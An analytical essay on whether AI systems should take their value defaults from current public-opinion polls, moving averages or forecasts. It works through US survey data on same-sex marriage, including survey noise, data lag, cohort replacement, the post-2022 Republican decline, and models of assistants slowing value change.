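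A higher error rate doesn't prove that anyone's values changed. If a person randomly departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, even a perfect model of their usual view will be wrong 15% of the time. In three of four tests, errors for the unsteady group increased with the number of questions since training, which is better evidence of change. Constant random noise would not cause that increase, but growing fatigue might, since each session took about 22 minutes.

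Asking the same question twice in one session helps separate noise from lasting change, because few people will change their values in 22 minutes. If people give something other than their usual answer 10% of the time, two answers from the same person will differ 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), even when nobody changes their mind.

Now suppose that 6% of people do change their minds between two surveys. The share whose answers differ rises only to about 22%:

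$$0.94 \times 0.18 + 0.06 \times 0.82 \approx 0.22$$

More than three quarters of people who give a different answer when asked again have not changed their minds, so a system that updated whenever a user's answer changed would mostly be responding to noise.

The noise distorts the overall trend much less. If all 6% moved from opposition to support, measured support would rise by 4.8 points, so a large survey would capture four fifths of the change. A developer can therefore track public opinion despite inconsistent individual answers, but probably needs to ask a particular user why their answers differed to know whether that user's opinion has changed. Keswani and colleagues also call for richer data on people's reasons.

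The study measures how much inconsistency a developer should allow for before interpreting a difference between two sets of ratings as moral change. It lasted only days, so it can't show how quickly moral opinions change over years, but its authors expect larger changes over longer periods.

### The cost of delay

Even honest and perfectly consistent answers go out of date. If private support changes by $v$ points a year and the data are $a$ years old on average while the model is in use, the average error is

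$$\text{error} = v \times a.$$

With support rising by two points a year and data three years old, the model's picture of public opinion is six points too low.

Data can easily get that old. Suppose a developer collects ratings over one year, releases the model 18 months after the last rating, and keeps it in use for two years. The ratings are on average two years old at release and four years old when the developer withdraws the model, so the error grows from four points to eight. If people use the model equally throughout, the average age of the ratings during use is three years.

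The table assumes that changes in Gallup's series reflect real changes in private opinion and applies a three-year delay to them. The last column also assumes that respondents overstated their support by three points, roughly what the American list experiments on marriage suggested, though those results were also consistent with no overstatement.

| Period | Change in support per year | Error from delay alone | Error with support also overstated by 3 points |
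|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2022 | +1.7 points | 5 points too low | 2 points too low |
| 2009–2015 | +3.3 | 10 too low | 7 too low |
| 2023–2026 | −2.0 | 6 too high | 9 too high |

While support was rising, the two errors partly cancelled, so a developer's target could have been fairly accurate by luck. Once support began to fall, the errors added together.

A larger sample would not reduce the error from delay. A survey of a million people would have almost no sampling error, but if it were three years old and opinion had moved by six points, it would still be off by six points. Past a certain sample size, a developer would do better to spend its money on repeating the survey.

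### What the developers say about updating

Neither of the two best-known documents on model behaviour seems to tie its revisions to regular measurements of public opinion. OpenAI says it usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, meaning ahead of what its models currently do, not in anticipation of changes in public opinion.

The same account lists what prompts most revisions: public feedback, problems found inside the company, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities or products. Feedback could convey a change in public values, but the people who choose to send it may differ a lot from those who don't. The list has no timetable for repeating the 2025 consultation, although OpenAI said when it released an earlier version of the Spec that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

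OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganised version of the Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company promises to keep improving the document as it learns from research, real-world use and feedback, but the promise includes no date for asking the public again.

Revising the Spec also makes progress harder to measure, because a model's score can fall even if its behavior hasn't changed. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, newer ones complied better. The company thinks most of this improvement is real, but that a small part arose because it judged older models by policies written after their release.

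According to The Decoder, Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude a "living document" and asked for feedback from earlier versions of Claude and from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Experts may well notice that a passage is out of date, but they are not a sample of the public, and earlier models may have the same lag that Daryani and colleagues found.

Anthropic might reply that it relies on broad principles, which should need less updating. Views on same-sex marriage changed between 1996 and 2022, but the commitment to fairness didn't have to. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, agree that abstract values can guide people across many times and places. They add that how an abstract value translates into action depends on context, and that concrete values can become outdated. Someone or something therefore still has to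 decide what fairness currently requires for a same-sex couple.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's new Model Spec warning that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. The Spec also adds a default of following relevant social norms. A model whose idea of those norms comes from its training text could comply with both parts of the Spec and still follow the norms of several years ago.

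## Reading a trend and projecting it forward

A developer could try to update old survey data by adding the change expected since people answered. This works only if the developer knows why the poll figures are rising and has reason to expect them to keep rising at the same pace.

### Four things that can move a poll series

If a pollster finds 50% support one year and 55% a few years later, some people may have changed their minds. Support could also rise without anyone changing their mind, if older opponents died while younger supporters turned 18. Demographers call this *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is everyone born in the same period. People may also have become more or less candid, or the pollster may have changed the survey, for example by rewording the question or moving it from the telephone to the web.

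Cohort replacement is slow but fairly predictable, because everyone who will turn 18 in the next decade has already been born. A change in the survey shifts the series only once, while a shift caused by people changing their minds can reverse.

Most poll series are *repeated cross-sections*, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Researchers can sort each sample by year of birth to follow a generation, but not individual people. In a *panel*, they question the same people each time.

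| What happened | In repeated cross-sections | In a panel |
|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | Support changes within generations | The same people give new answers and keep to them |
| Cohort replacement | The total changes but each generation stays where it was | Nothing changes, because no new adults join |
| People became more or less candid | Looks like people changing their minds | Also looks like people changing their minds |
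| The pollster changed the survey | The total may jump when the new version starts | The same, if the panel's questions changed |

Someone who privately supported same-sex marriage in 2006 but first admitted it in 2012 appears, in either design, to have changed their mind. List experiments at both dates could in principle distinguish a change in candour from a change in opinion, but they are too imprecise to detect any but large changes in candour.

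Pollsters can check for the effect of a new survey by running it alongside the old one. Gallup did this when it changed "marriages between homosexuals" to "marriages between same-sex couples" in its question. In May 2006, half the sample heard each version, and support was 39% with the old wording and 42% with the new. With roughly 500 people in each half, chance could easily explain the difference, so the new wording probably didn't distort the series much.

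Wording can still distort a trend. *Gay Marriage Tends to be More Popular than Same-Sex Marriage* (Husser and Fernandez, 2016) reports nine telephone experiments with 6,921 registered voters in North Carolina between 2013 and 2016. Support was 47.0% when interviewers said "gay marriage" and 42.1% when they said "same-sex marriage". Over the same three years, support in these surveys rose by only 3.6 points. Comparing an early poll that used one term with a late poll that used the other could have more than doubled the apparent rise or turned it into a fall, depending on which term came first.

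The effect varied widely, though, from 12 points in one survey to three points in the opposite direction in another. Husser and Fernandez also cite a review of 138 surveys that found no systematic difference between the terms.

### New generations and changed minds

With repeated cross-sections, researchers can split a change in total support, $\Delta P$, into two parts:

$$\Delta P = \sum_c \bar w_c\,\Delta p_c + \sum_c \bar p_c\,\Delta w_c$$

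Here $p_c$ is support within cohort $c$, $w_c$ is that cohort's share of the adult population, and a bar marks the average of a quantity's values at the two dates. The first sum is the change within cohorts, and the second is the change due to cohort replacement.

The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* reports that between 2003 and 2013, support for same-sex marriage rose from 17% to 31% among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980. If a country had only these two generations, and the older one shrank from 60% of adults to 40% over the same period, total support would rise by 23.8 points, from 30.6% to 54.4%. Changes within the generations would contribute 16.5 points, and the changing mix of generations the other 7.3, or about a third.

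In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (2011), the sociologist Dawn Baunach found a similar split in real survey data. Baunach estimated that cohort replacement explained about a third of the rise in support, and that much of the rise came from individuals changing their minds. Baunach told KCUR (2013), a Kansas City radio station, that 72% of Americans disapproved of gay marriage in 1988 and only 13% approved. By 2010, disapproval had fallen by almost half.

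*Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020) reached much the same conclusion from 13,483 adults surveyed in 1988 and between 2004 and 2018. The rise was mainly a period effect, meaning that support grew among people of all ages.

These results depend on an assumption about ageing. A person's age is the survey year minus their year of birth, so no data set can vary age, year and generation independently. If people became less supportive as they aged, for example, the period effect would have to be even larger to produce the rise that pollsters saw within each generation. Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that ageing has little or no effect. "Change within cohorts" also includes any change in how candid people are, so Baunach's two thirds is better read as the share of the change that came from people changing their answers, whether or not they changed their minds.

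Simple arithmetic supports the main finding without any model. About 1.5% of American adults are replaced each year, or about 9% over six years. Even if every person who died had opposed same-sex marriage and every new adult supported it, replacement would raise support by only about nine points. Surveys by Pew Research Center (2012) found that support rose 13 points, from 35% in 2006 to 48% in 2012.

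With a more realistic gap of 34 points between the old and the young, as in the 2003 figures, replacement adds about half a point a year, or 13 of the 44 points that Gallup's measure gained between 1996 and 2022.

### Asking the same people again

A panel should show all those changed minds directly, but one of the best-known panels on the subject didn't. For *What is Marriage?*, Emerson and Essenburg (2013) interviewed the same 1,294 Americans in 2006 and 2012 and asked whether they agreed that "the only legal marriage should be between one man and one woman". Agreement went from 57% to 53%, which was not a statistically significant change.

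Many individuals did give a different answer. According to Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* (2013), 16% of those who agreed with the statement in 2006 disagreed in 2012, while 28% of those who had disagreed, the supporters of same-sex marriage, now agreed. Supporters were only about a third of the sample, so the people who switched in each direction made up about 9% of everyone interviewed.

When people answer inconsistently at random, about as many switch in one direction as in the other. In the earlier example, where people depart from their usual answer 10% of the time, 18% gave different answers when asked twice, and about half of those would move each way. Emerson and Essenburg found almost exactly this pattern, so possibly very few of the people who switched sides had changed their minds.

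A third interview helps to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If people who said yes in the first interview and no in the second had truly changed their minds, most would say no again in the third. If the switch was noise and opinion is evenly split, only about half would.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020). Their data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, which interviewed panels of people three times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the change they saw looked like short-term fluctuation or measurement error rather than lasting change. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

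Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* describes most core political attitudes as stable through adult life, and treats the pace of change on same-sex marriage, a high-profile issue, as unusual. A forecaster should not take the marriage trend as typical of moral questions. Survey Center on American Life (2021) reports that support for same-sex marriage rose by 38 points between the mid-1990s and 2021, while the share who thought abortion should be legal went from 57% to 60%.

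Pew found a 13-point rise in support in the same years that the panel found almost no change. Pacific Standard suggested that national opinion had shifted although most individuals hadn't changed their minds. The panel began in 2006 and so misses everyone who turned 18 later, but generational replacement would account for only about three of the 13 points. The questions also differed. People who are unsure tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and here agreeing meant opposing same-sex marriage. In addition, a four-point fall that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018), which used a national panel from 2008 to 2016, also concludes that opinion moved too fast for generational replacement to be the only cause.

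The 2006–2012 panel suggests that groups were moving apart. Agreement with the one-man-one-woman statement rose from 66% to 75% among people without a high school diploma and fell from 44% to 37% among those with postgraduate education. Opposite shifts like these can leave a national average almost unchanged. Some of these subgroups must have been small, so the exact figures are imprecise.

### Two polls in the summer of 2026

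Gallup's telephone poll in May 2026 found 65% support for same-sex marriage. In late July, an online poll for The Economist found 54%. Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%, Down From 71% Peak* (2026) compared the new figure with Gallup's 71% peak, which makes it look as if support had fallen 17 points in three years.

YouGov ran the July poll, and its own series shows no such collapse. In late June, YouGov (2026) also found 54% in favour. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that the firm's figures had ranged only from 51% to 55% since December 2025.

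Most of the gap between the two pollsters comes from people who took no side.

| 2026 poll | In favour | Opposed | No opinion or not sure | In favour, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | 65% | 32% | 3% | 67% |
| YouGov, July | 54% | 32% | 13% | 63% |

Opposition is identical in the two polls. Gallup's interviewers do not offer "no opinion" as an answer, so people have to volunteer it, while "not sure" is much easier to choose when it is listed on a screen. Excluding people without an opinion shrinks the gap from 11 points to four, which is within the polls' sampling error.

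Other differences between the polls could explain some of the rest. YouGov surveyed 1,559 adult citizens who had signed up to take surveys, while Gallup called random telephone numbers and interviewed adults whether or not they were citizens. Gallup asked whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, with the same rights as traditional ones, and YouGov asked whether they should be legal.

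Candour may also play a part. Some of YouGov's unsure respondents might have told a human interviewer that they were in favour. Opposition was equal in the two polls, which gives no sign that opponents concealed their views from Gallup's interviewers. It doesn't rule this out, though, because some of the 13% who told YouGov they were unsure may also have been opponents.

Within each series, the recent changes are modest. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) found 69% support in 2022 and 65% in its latest survey, Christian Today reports. A developer who estimated the trend by subtracting YouGov's 54% from Gallup's 71% would think support had fallen by almost six points a year since 2023, while Gallup's own polls imply a fall of two points a year.

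Even Gallup's six-point fall is only about twice its standard error. Comparing the latest poll with the highest one also tends to exaggerate a fall, because the highest poll in a series is often high partly by luck. Fitting a straight line to all five polls from 2022 to 2026 reduces this problem. The line falls by 1.5 points a year, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 2.8, so support has probably fallen, but the pace is very uncertain.

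### Extending the curve

A straight line from Gallup's 27% in 1996 through its 71% in 2022 gives the forecast of about 78% for 2026 mentioned earlier. The same line passes 100% around 2039, which is impossible, so forecasters often prefer an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

$$p(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since 1996, and $K$ is the ceiling that support approaches but never reaches. With $K$ at 100%, $a+bt$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It was −0.995 in 1996 and 0.895 in 2022, so it rose by an average of 0.0727 a year. At that rate it would reach 1.186 in 2026, which corresponds to 76.6% support.

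Gallup measured 65%. The straight line was almost 13 points too high and the logistic curve almost 12.

The ceiling of 100% is an assumption, and two data points can't test it. With a ceiling of 75%, a curve through the same two points gives a much better forecast for 2026, but fits the past much worse.

| Curve through the 1996 and 2022 polls | Value for 2009 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 49% | 77.8% |
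| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 49% | 76.6% |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 53% | 73.9% |
| Logistic, ceiling 75% | 57% | 72.6% |
| Gallup's result | 40% | 65% |

A forecaster who chose among these curves by how well they matched the 2009 poll would have rejected the one that did best in 2026. None of them could have been right, because a rising logistic curve never turns down. Anyone who uses one assumes that opinion won't reverse.

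Projecting a flat trend forward can fail just as badly. Keleher and Smith report that the share of Americans who called sex between two adults of the same sex "always wrong" stayed between 70% and 78% from 1973 to 1991. A forecaster in 1991 would reasonably have predicted that it would stay in that range, but by 2004 it had fallen to 57%.

### The turn among Republicans

The national average fell after 2022 mainly because one party's supporters changed direction.

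| Gallup | 2004 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 87% | 87% |
| Independents | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| Republicans | 22% | 55% | 37% |

The 2004 figures come from *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026). If the three groups are about equal in size, Republicans account for three quarters of the national drop. With about 300 Republicans in each poll, their 18-point drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is better established than the national drop.

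A forecaster who had looked at the parties separately would not have seen this coming before 2022. Between 2004 and 2022, support rose by 33 points among both Democrats and Republicans, so the gap between them was 32 points at both dates. It then widened to 50 points in four years. Separate forecasts for each party would have shown where the national forecast was going wrong soon after 2022.

In 2011, *The Big Shift*, from the think tank Third Way, reported that a quarter of self-described conservatives favoured marriage for gay couples, and that their support had grown by three points a year since 2008. At that pace, it would have reached 58% in 2022 and 70% in 2026. Conservatives and Republicans are not the same group, but compared with Republican support, this projection would have seemed about right for 11 years, then been more than 30 points too high four years later.

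Support within a party can change because people switch parties. If Republicans who support same-sex marriage start calling themselves independents, Republican support falls without anyone changing their mind about marriage. Party switching can't be the main explanation here, because it would have left the national figure unchanged and probably raised support among independents, whose support also fell.

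The widening gap makes the national figure more sensitive to who is in the sample. A poll with four points too many Republicans and four too few Democrats would now understate national support by two points, compared with 1.3 in 2022. Gallup weighted its 2026 sample to match recent estimates of party identification, which limits this error as long as those estimates are right.

Cohort replacement can't explain the six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage since 2022. In May 2026, 78% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported it, compared with 52% of those aged 55 or over, so replacing the old with the young at 1.5% a year should have added about 1.6 points. Either support among people who were adults throughout has fallen by more than six points, or they have become more willing to admit their opposition.

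Politics is a likely cause. Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, told Lotz that the 2024 election campaign may have contributed. Gallup's report notes that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. The campaign can't fully explain the change, because Americans' moral acceptance of gay and lesbian relations had already dropped by seven points between 2022 and 2023.

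Opponents of same-sex marriage kept fighting it after they lost in court. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that lawmakers in at least 11 states introduced bills calling for a ban, though most made little progress. Measures to protect same-sex marriage came up in a similar number of states. In 2025, the Southern Baptist Convention voted overwhelmingly for reversing the Supreme Court's decision. These campaigns may be a response to the shift among Republicans, a cause of it, or both.

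A trend can provoke a reaction that ends it, but it can also reinforce itself. The Survey Center on American Life says support for same-sex marriage rose so far partly because many people believed it was inevitable. If so, published forecasts of victory may have helped bring it about, and would have been less accurate if nobody had read them. Curves fitted to past polls leave out both effects.

### How earlier forecasts fared

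Pacific Standard ended its 2013 article by arguing that current trends and the deaths of older people suggested acceptance of gay marriage would continue to grow, even if individuals weren't changing their minds.

Gallup's figure rose from 54% that July to 71% by 2022, so the forecast was right about the direction for nine years. But it relied partly on cohort replacement, which would have added only four or five of those 17 points. The forecast has been wrong about the direction since 2023, though support in 2026 is still 11 points higher than when the article appeared. Because it named no date or amount, a reader can count it as a success or a failure.

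In April 2009, the statistician Nate Silver published a model, fitted to past votes on state bans on same-sex marriage, that predicted when voters in each state would turn against a ban. Mississippi came last, in 2024. After the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, states could no longer enforce such bans, so the later predictions were never properly tested. The closest substitute is PRRI's *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States*, which draws on surveys from 2025. Only Mississippi, at 47%, and Arkansas, at 50%, lacked majority support for same-sex marriage.

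Silver's forecast did well by that standard. Looking 16 years ahead, it picked the right state to come last and was only slightly early. But forecasting which side of 50% a state will be on is easier than forecasting a percentage. The fall in national support since 2022 would barely affect Silver's record, because most states were far enough above 50% to lose six points and keep their majority.

### What a usable forecast would state

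A developer should know how a projected trend would have performed in the past before relying on it. The table shows two kinds of forecast of Gallup's figure four years ahead. One extends a straight line from the 1996 poll through the poll in the year the forecast is made, and the other assumes the figure will not change.

| Forecast made in | For | Straight line | No change | Gallup found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
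| 2006 | 2010 | 48% | 42% | 44% |
| 2010 | 2014 | 49% | 44% | 55% |
| 2014 | 2018 | 61% | 55% | 67% |
| 2018 | 2022 | 74% | 67% | 71% |
| 2022 | 2026 | 78% | 71% | 65% |

The straight-line forecast missed by 6.4 points on average, and the no-change forecast by 7.0. Extending the trend was barely better than using the latest poll, even on an issue famous for its steady trend. The line was too low when opinion moved fastest and too high when the rise slowed and then reversed.

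A developer can't do much with the statement that support is growing. A forecast it could use, and later check, would give at least:

- the population, the exact question, the pollster, and how the figure treats people who are unsure
- a date and a percentage, with a range and the probability that the result will fall inside it
- the assumed causes of the change, including any ceiling and whether the trend can reverse
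- separate figures for groups that might diverge
- the errors that the same method made in the past, next to those of a no-change forecast
- a result that would make the forecaster abandon it before the target date.

For example, a no-change forecast for May 2030 is that 65% of American adults will tell Gallup's telephone interviewers that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. If future errors resemble the five in the table, the 95% range is about 16 points either way, from 49% to 81%. Five errors are too few to estimate that range well, and a forecaster with good evidence about why Republicans' views are changing could perhaps narrow it. Cohort replacement, the one cause that is easy to predict, should add less than two points by May 2030.

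## Following present opinion: one date, a moving average or no single answer

Over four years, assuming that Gallup's figure would stay the same worked almost as well as extending its trend, so a developer might reasonably follow current opinion instead of forecasting it. It could use a single survey (a *snapshot target*) or an average of recent surveys, updated as new ones arrive (a *moving-average target*). It could also have its system present the range of opinion instead of choosing one view.

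### The case for a snapshot

The best argument for a snapshot is that living people have authority over the systems that affect them. If a chatbot's defaults came from a forecast of what Americans will believe in 2040, its users could fairly object that the defaults affect them now and nobody asked for their views.

This doesn't show that the majority should always win. Two men who wanted a wedding speech in 1996 were living people too, and a poll that year would have found most people opposed to their marriage.

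Claims about present opinion can also be checked. If a developer says that 65% of Americans support same-sex marriage, another pollster can ask a new sample the same question next month, whereas a claim about opinion in 2040 can't be checked until then. But a second poll only checks what people say, because respondents may misreport their views in both polls.

Finally, a developer that follows present opinion doesn't have to judge which direction is progress. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that waits until values have changed and then adapts to them. Freedman contrasts this with ProgressGym, an earlier project that tries to extrapolate moral development. Adapting afterwards is easier than extrapolating, and the method works the same way whichever direction opinion moves. A developer using it would have followed support for same-sex marriage as it rose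 until 2022 and as it fell afterwards. People who think the recent fall is a moral mistake will see that as a defect.

Freedman also gives an example of what could happen if nobody updates the snapshot. Suppose the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI had succeeded and given their system the values of their time, and people now used it as widely as they use chatbots. We would find its values repressive, and it would keep pushing society back towards them. A developer could avoid this by repeating the survey and retraining the system, but Freedman expects many to delay because of the expense.

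### When the month decides the answer

Even a recent poll is unreliable when opinion is close to a threshold. Gallup found 44% support for same-sex marriage in 2010 and 53% in May 2011. A system that followed the majority would have had opposite defaults depending on which poll its developer used.

Suppose true support is 49% and rising by 3.3 points a year, the average pace between 2009 and 2015. It would reach 51% in about seven months. Lotz gives the margin of error of Gallup's 2026 poll as ±4 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.04 points. About 31% of polls with that error would show a majority when true support is 49%, and about 69% would when it is 51%. The month of the survey could therefore determine the system's default for as long as the model stays in use.

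The developer could wait to switch until a poll shows at least 54% support. If true support were 50%, a single poll would reach that level by luck about one time in 40. But true support would take more than a year to rise from 50% to 54%, so the system would usually switch late.

### Averaging several years

A moving average reduces the luck of any one poll by including older ones. Suppose a developer averages $k$ yearly surveys, or waves. The newest is current and the oldest is $k-1$ years old, so their average age is $(k-1)/2$ years. If opinion moves $r$ points a year, the average lags behind by $r(k-1)/2$ points. If each wave has standard error $s$, averaging cuts the variance from $s^2$ to $s^2/k$. The expected squared error is then

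$$\left(\frac{r(k-1)}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

Averaging more waves makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The table gives the square root of the total, in percentage points, with the best choice in bold. The pace of 1.7 points a year is the average rise in Gallup's measure from 1996 to 2022. The list experiment is the earlier example with 2,000 people and a standard error of 4.09.

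| Waves averaged | Poll, opinion moving 1.7 points a year | List experiment, 1.7 points a year | Poll, 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | **2.0** |
| 2 | **1.7** | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | **2.9** | 5.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

At the slower pace, the developer should average two polls or three list experiments. List experiments better protect candour, but averaging three of them means relying on older data, with an average age of a year instead of six months. The third list experiment barely helps, so a developer who wants more current data could leave it out.

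When opinion moves by five points a year, only the latest poll should count. Adding last year's wave helps only if the yearly change $r$ is less than about 1.4 times the standard error $s$, or 2.9 points a year for this poll. Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than that between 2009 and 2015. So averaging works worst when opinion is changing rapidly, which is also when a single poll is most likely to put opinion on the wrong side of a threshold.

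Choosing $k$ also requires an estimate of $r$, which comes from the same noisy polls. The line fitted earlier to Gallup's results since 2022 falls by 1.5 points a year, but the true pace could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The best number of polls to average is six at the slow end of that range and two at the fast end. For 2026, the estimate of support is 65% using only the latest poll, 66.5% averaging the last two and 67.3% averaging the last three.

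The formula assumes that opinion changes steadily. If support suddenly dropped six points and stayed there, a three-wave average would show a drop of two points in the first year, four in the second and the full six only in the third.

It also assumes that the waves are independent, so that their errors tend to cancel, but errors shared by every wave don't. Shared errors can make the choice of method depend on whether support is rising or falling. Suppose direct questions always overstate support by three points and list experiments have no bias. If support is rising by 1.7 points a year, the lag in a two-poll average of direct questions offsets some of the overstatement. The average's typical error is then 2.6 points, slightly better than the 2.9 points for three list experiments. If support is falling at the same pace, the lag adds to the overstatement and the typical error is 4.1 points,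 clearly worse than the list experiments' 2.9.

Averaging is less attractive when there is a delay between the survey and the system's use. If the newest wave is on average three years old while people use the model, and support moves steadily by 1.7 points a year, the latest wave alone is more accurate than any average, even for the list experiment. With a lag that long, the reduction in sampling error from averaging doesn't make up for the extra lag.

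### Moving averages in training

Developers can give recent data more weight without discarding old data, for example by setting each year's target to $\lambda$ times the new survey result plus $(1-\lambda)$ times last year's target. If $\lambda = 2/(k+1)$, then once this method has run for a while it has the same lag and sampling error as a plain average of the last $k$ surveys, so the trade-off between lag and sampling error is the same. An average of two surveys corresponds to $\lambda = 2/3$ and an average of three to $\lambda = 1/2$.

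*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies this idea to preference data. It modifies direct preference optimization to discount older comparisons, and also tests a version that uses only a sliding window of recent ones. Ordinary training treats a change in preferences as noise and learns mostly the old preferences, because most of the data reflect them. Both methods did significantly better than ordinary training when preferences had changed a lot, and discounting did about as well as ordinary training when they had hardly changed.

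Freedman's system keeps a panel of simulated jurors up to date:

1. Researchers train a small set of shared scoring functions on many people's preferences. Each person then has a set of weights that shows how much each function matters to them.
2. The language model proposes several responses, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. At regular intervals, new people answer a small set of questions. The researchers estimate only the new people's weights, which is much cheaper than retraining everything, and remove the oldest jurors.

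Freedman proves a limit on how far the jury can be from the current population. The limit has three parts: error in estimating each juror's weights, sampling error, and staleness of at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$, where $\omega$ is the number of periods in the window and $\delta$ is the most that values can move in one period. The staleness term has the same form as $r(k-1)/2$ in the polling formula. The limit applies only to changes that the original scoring functions can express. If people start to care about something those functions leave out, new weights won't capture it.

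Mixing jurors from different dates can also make the result depend on the voting rule, a problem that averaging percentages doesn't have. Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using invented weights for moral concerns such as equality, authority and purity. On a question about marriage, each century's jury most often chose a different response. In repeated draws of a mixed jury, the 16th-century favourite won most often under two voting rules, though less than half the time, and the 20th-century favourite won most often under the other two. The mixed jury's most frequent winner was never a response that only the 21st-century jury favoured, on any of the three topics tested. These centuries are much further apart than the waves in a real window would be, and the results depend on the invented weights. Still, someone has to choose the voting rule, and in a divided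 jury that choice may matter as much as the date.

### When a fixed target holds back change

So far we have assumed that opinion changes regardless of what the AI system does. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind drop that assumption in their July 2026 model, described earlier, in which an assistant's estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ can become outdated. The model also includes an "environment" $E$, the set of values that would serve people best under current conditions.

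For a single user, without the influence of friends or random exploration, the model is

$$\dot V = \alpha(M-V) + w(E-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M),$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its estimate with strength $\alpha$, experience pulls the user towards $E$ with strength $w$, and the estimate catches up with the user at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a constant speed $v$, the user ends up trailing them by

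$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Without an assistant, the gap would be $v/w$, which is 20 time steps' worth of change at the paper's standard settings ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, $w$ 0.05). The assistant doubles it to 40. If $\lambda$ were 0.01, the gap with the assistant would be 220 steps' worth.

An assistant that never updates can stop the user from fully adjusting to a change, not just slow them down. If conditions change once and then stay the same, the user eventually catches up with any positive $\lambda$. But if $\lambda$ is zero and the other settings are unchanged, the user moves a third of the way and stops, because the pull of the old estimate balances the pull of experience.

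Tomašev and colleagues also consider an assistant that learns from its user but also has fixed values from its developer. If the assistant adjusts to both at the same rate, the user ends up halfway between the developer's values and $E$. This is the closest case in the paper to a snapshot target that nobody updates.

The effect is larger when institutions follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues call this *double stagnation*, because the assistants slow changes in people, which then slows changes in the conditions people are adapting to. If institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, norms change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even without assistants. With the standard assistants, norms change at a third of that speed. With assistants that never update, norms eventually stop changing.

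These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions about AI use. It assumes that everyone has an assistant and uses it more when the assistant's estimate is close to their own values, whether or not those values suit current conditions. A user and an assistant can therefore be out of date together while the user remains satisfied, which the paper calls a *trust trap*. But in the equation for $V$, the assistant's pull doesn't depend on use, so someone who has nearly stopped using it is pulled as hard as someone who consults it every day. This probably exaggerates the lock-in.

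The model also assumes that people's values should move towards $E$, so it isn't surprising that under constant change any positive $\alpha$ leaves people worse off, since the assistant only ever pulls them towards the past. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. When conditions barely change, a strong pull simply makes the assistant consistent.

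One remedy in the paper weakens the assistant's pull when the user is far from $E$. To do that, a developer would have to judge where people's values ought to be, and using a snapshot was supposed to avoid that judgment. Updating the assistant's estimate faster doesn't require it, and has little downside in the model because the assistant observes its user's values without error. For a developer relying on surveys, faster updates would increase sampling error.

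### Commitments behind the answers

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to snapshots for a different reason. They argue that a person has several layers of preference at once: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A snapshot may misrepresent someone's longer-term commitments even if it correctly records what they wanted that day.

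Someone might tell Gallup that same-sex marriages shouldn't be valid because the subject makes them uncomfortable, even though they are firmly committed to equal treatment under the law. A poll would record the discomfort. Averaging three years of answers to the same question might measure the discomfort more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure the commitment to equal treatment.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want AI systems to promote people's well-being over the whole course of an interaction, subject to limits on how the system may change them. They propose five:

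- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set a person's wants, goals and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the system shouldn't shift preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make factual mistakes behind people's preferences worse.
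- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Bounding assistants' influence on people's opinions would help a developer that uses surveys, because if assistants change those opinions, the next survey partly measures the assistants' effect. But the developer would need to know how opinion would have changed without the assistants. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and that comparing with no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences already involve harm such as discrimination.

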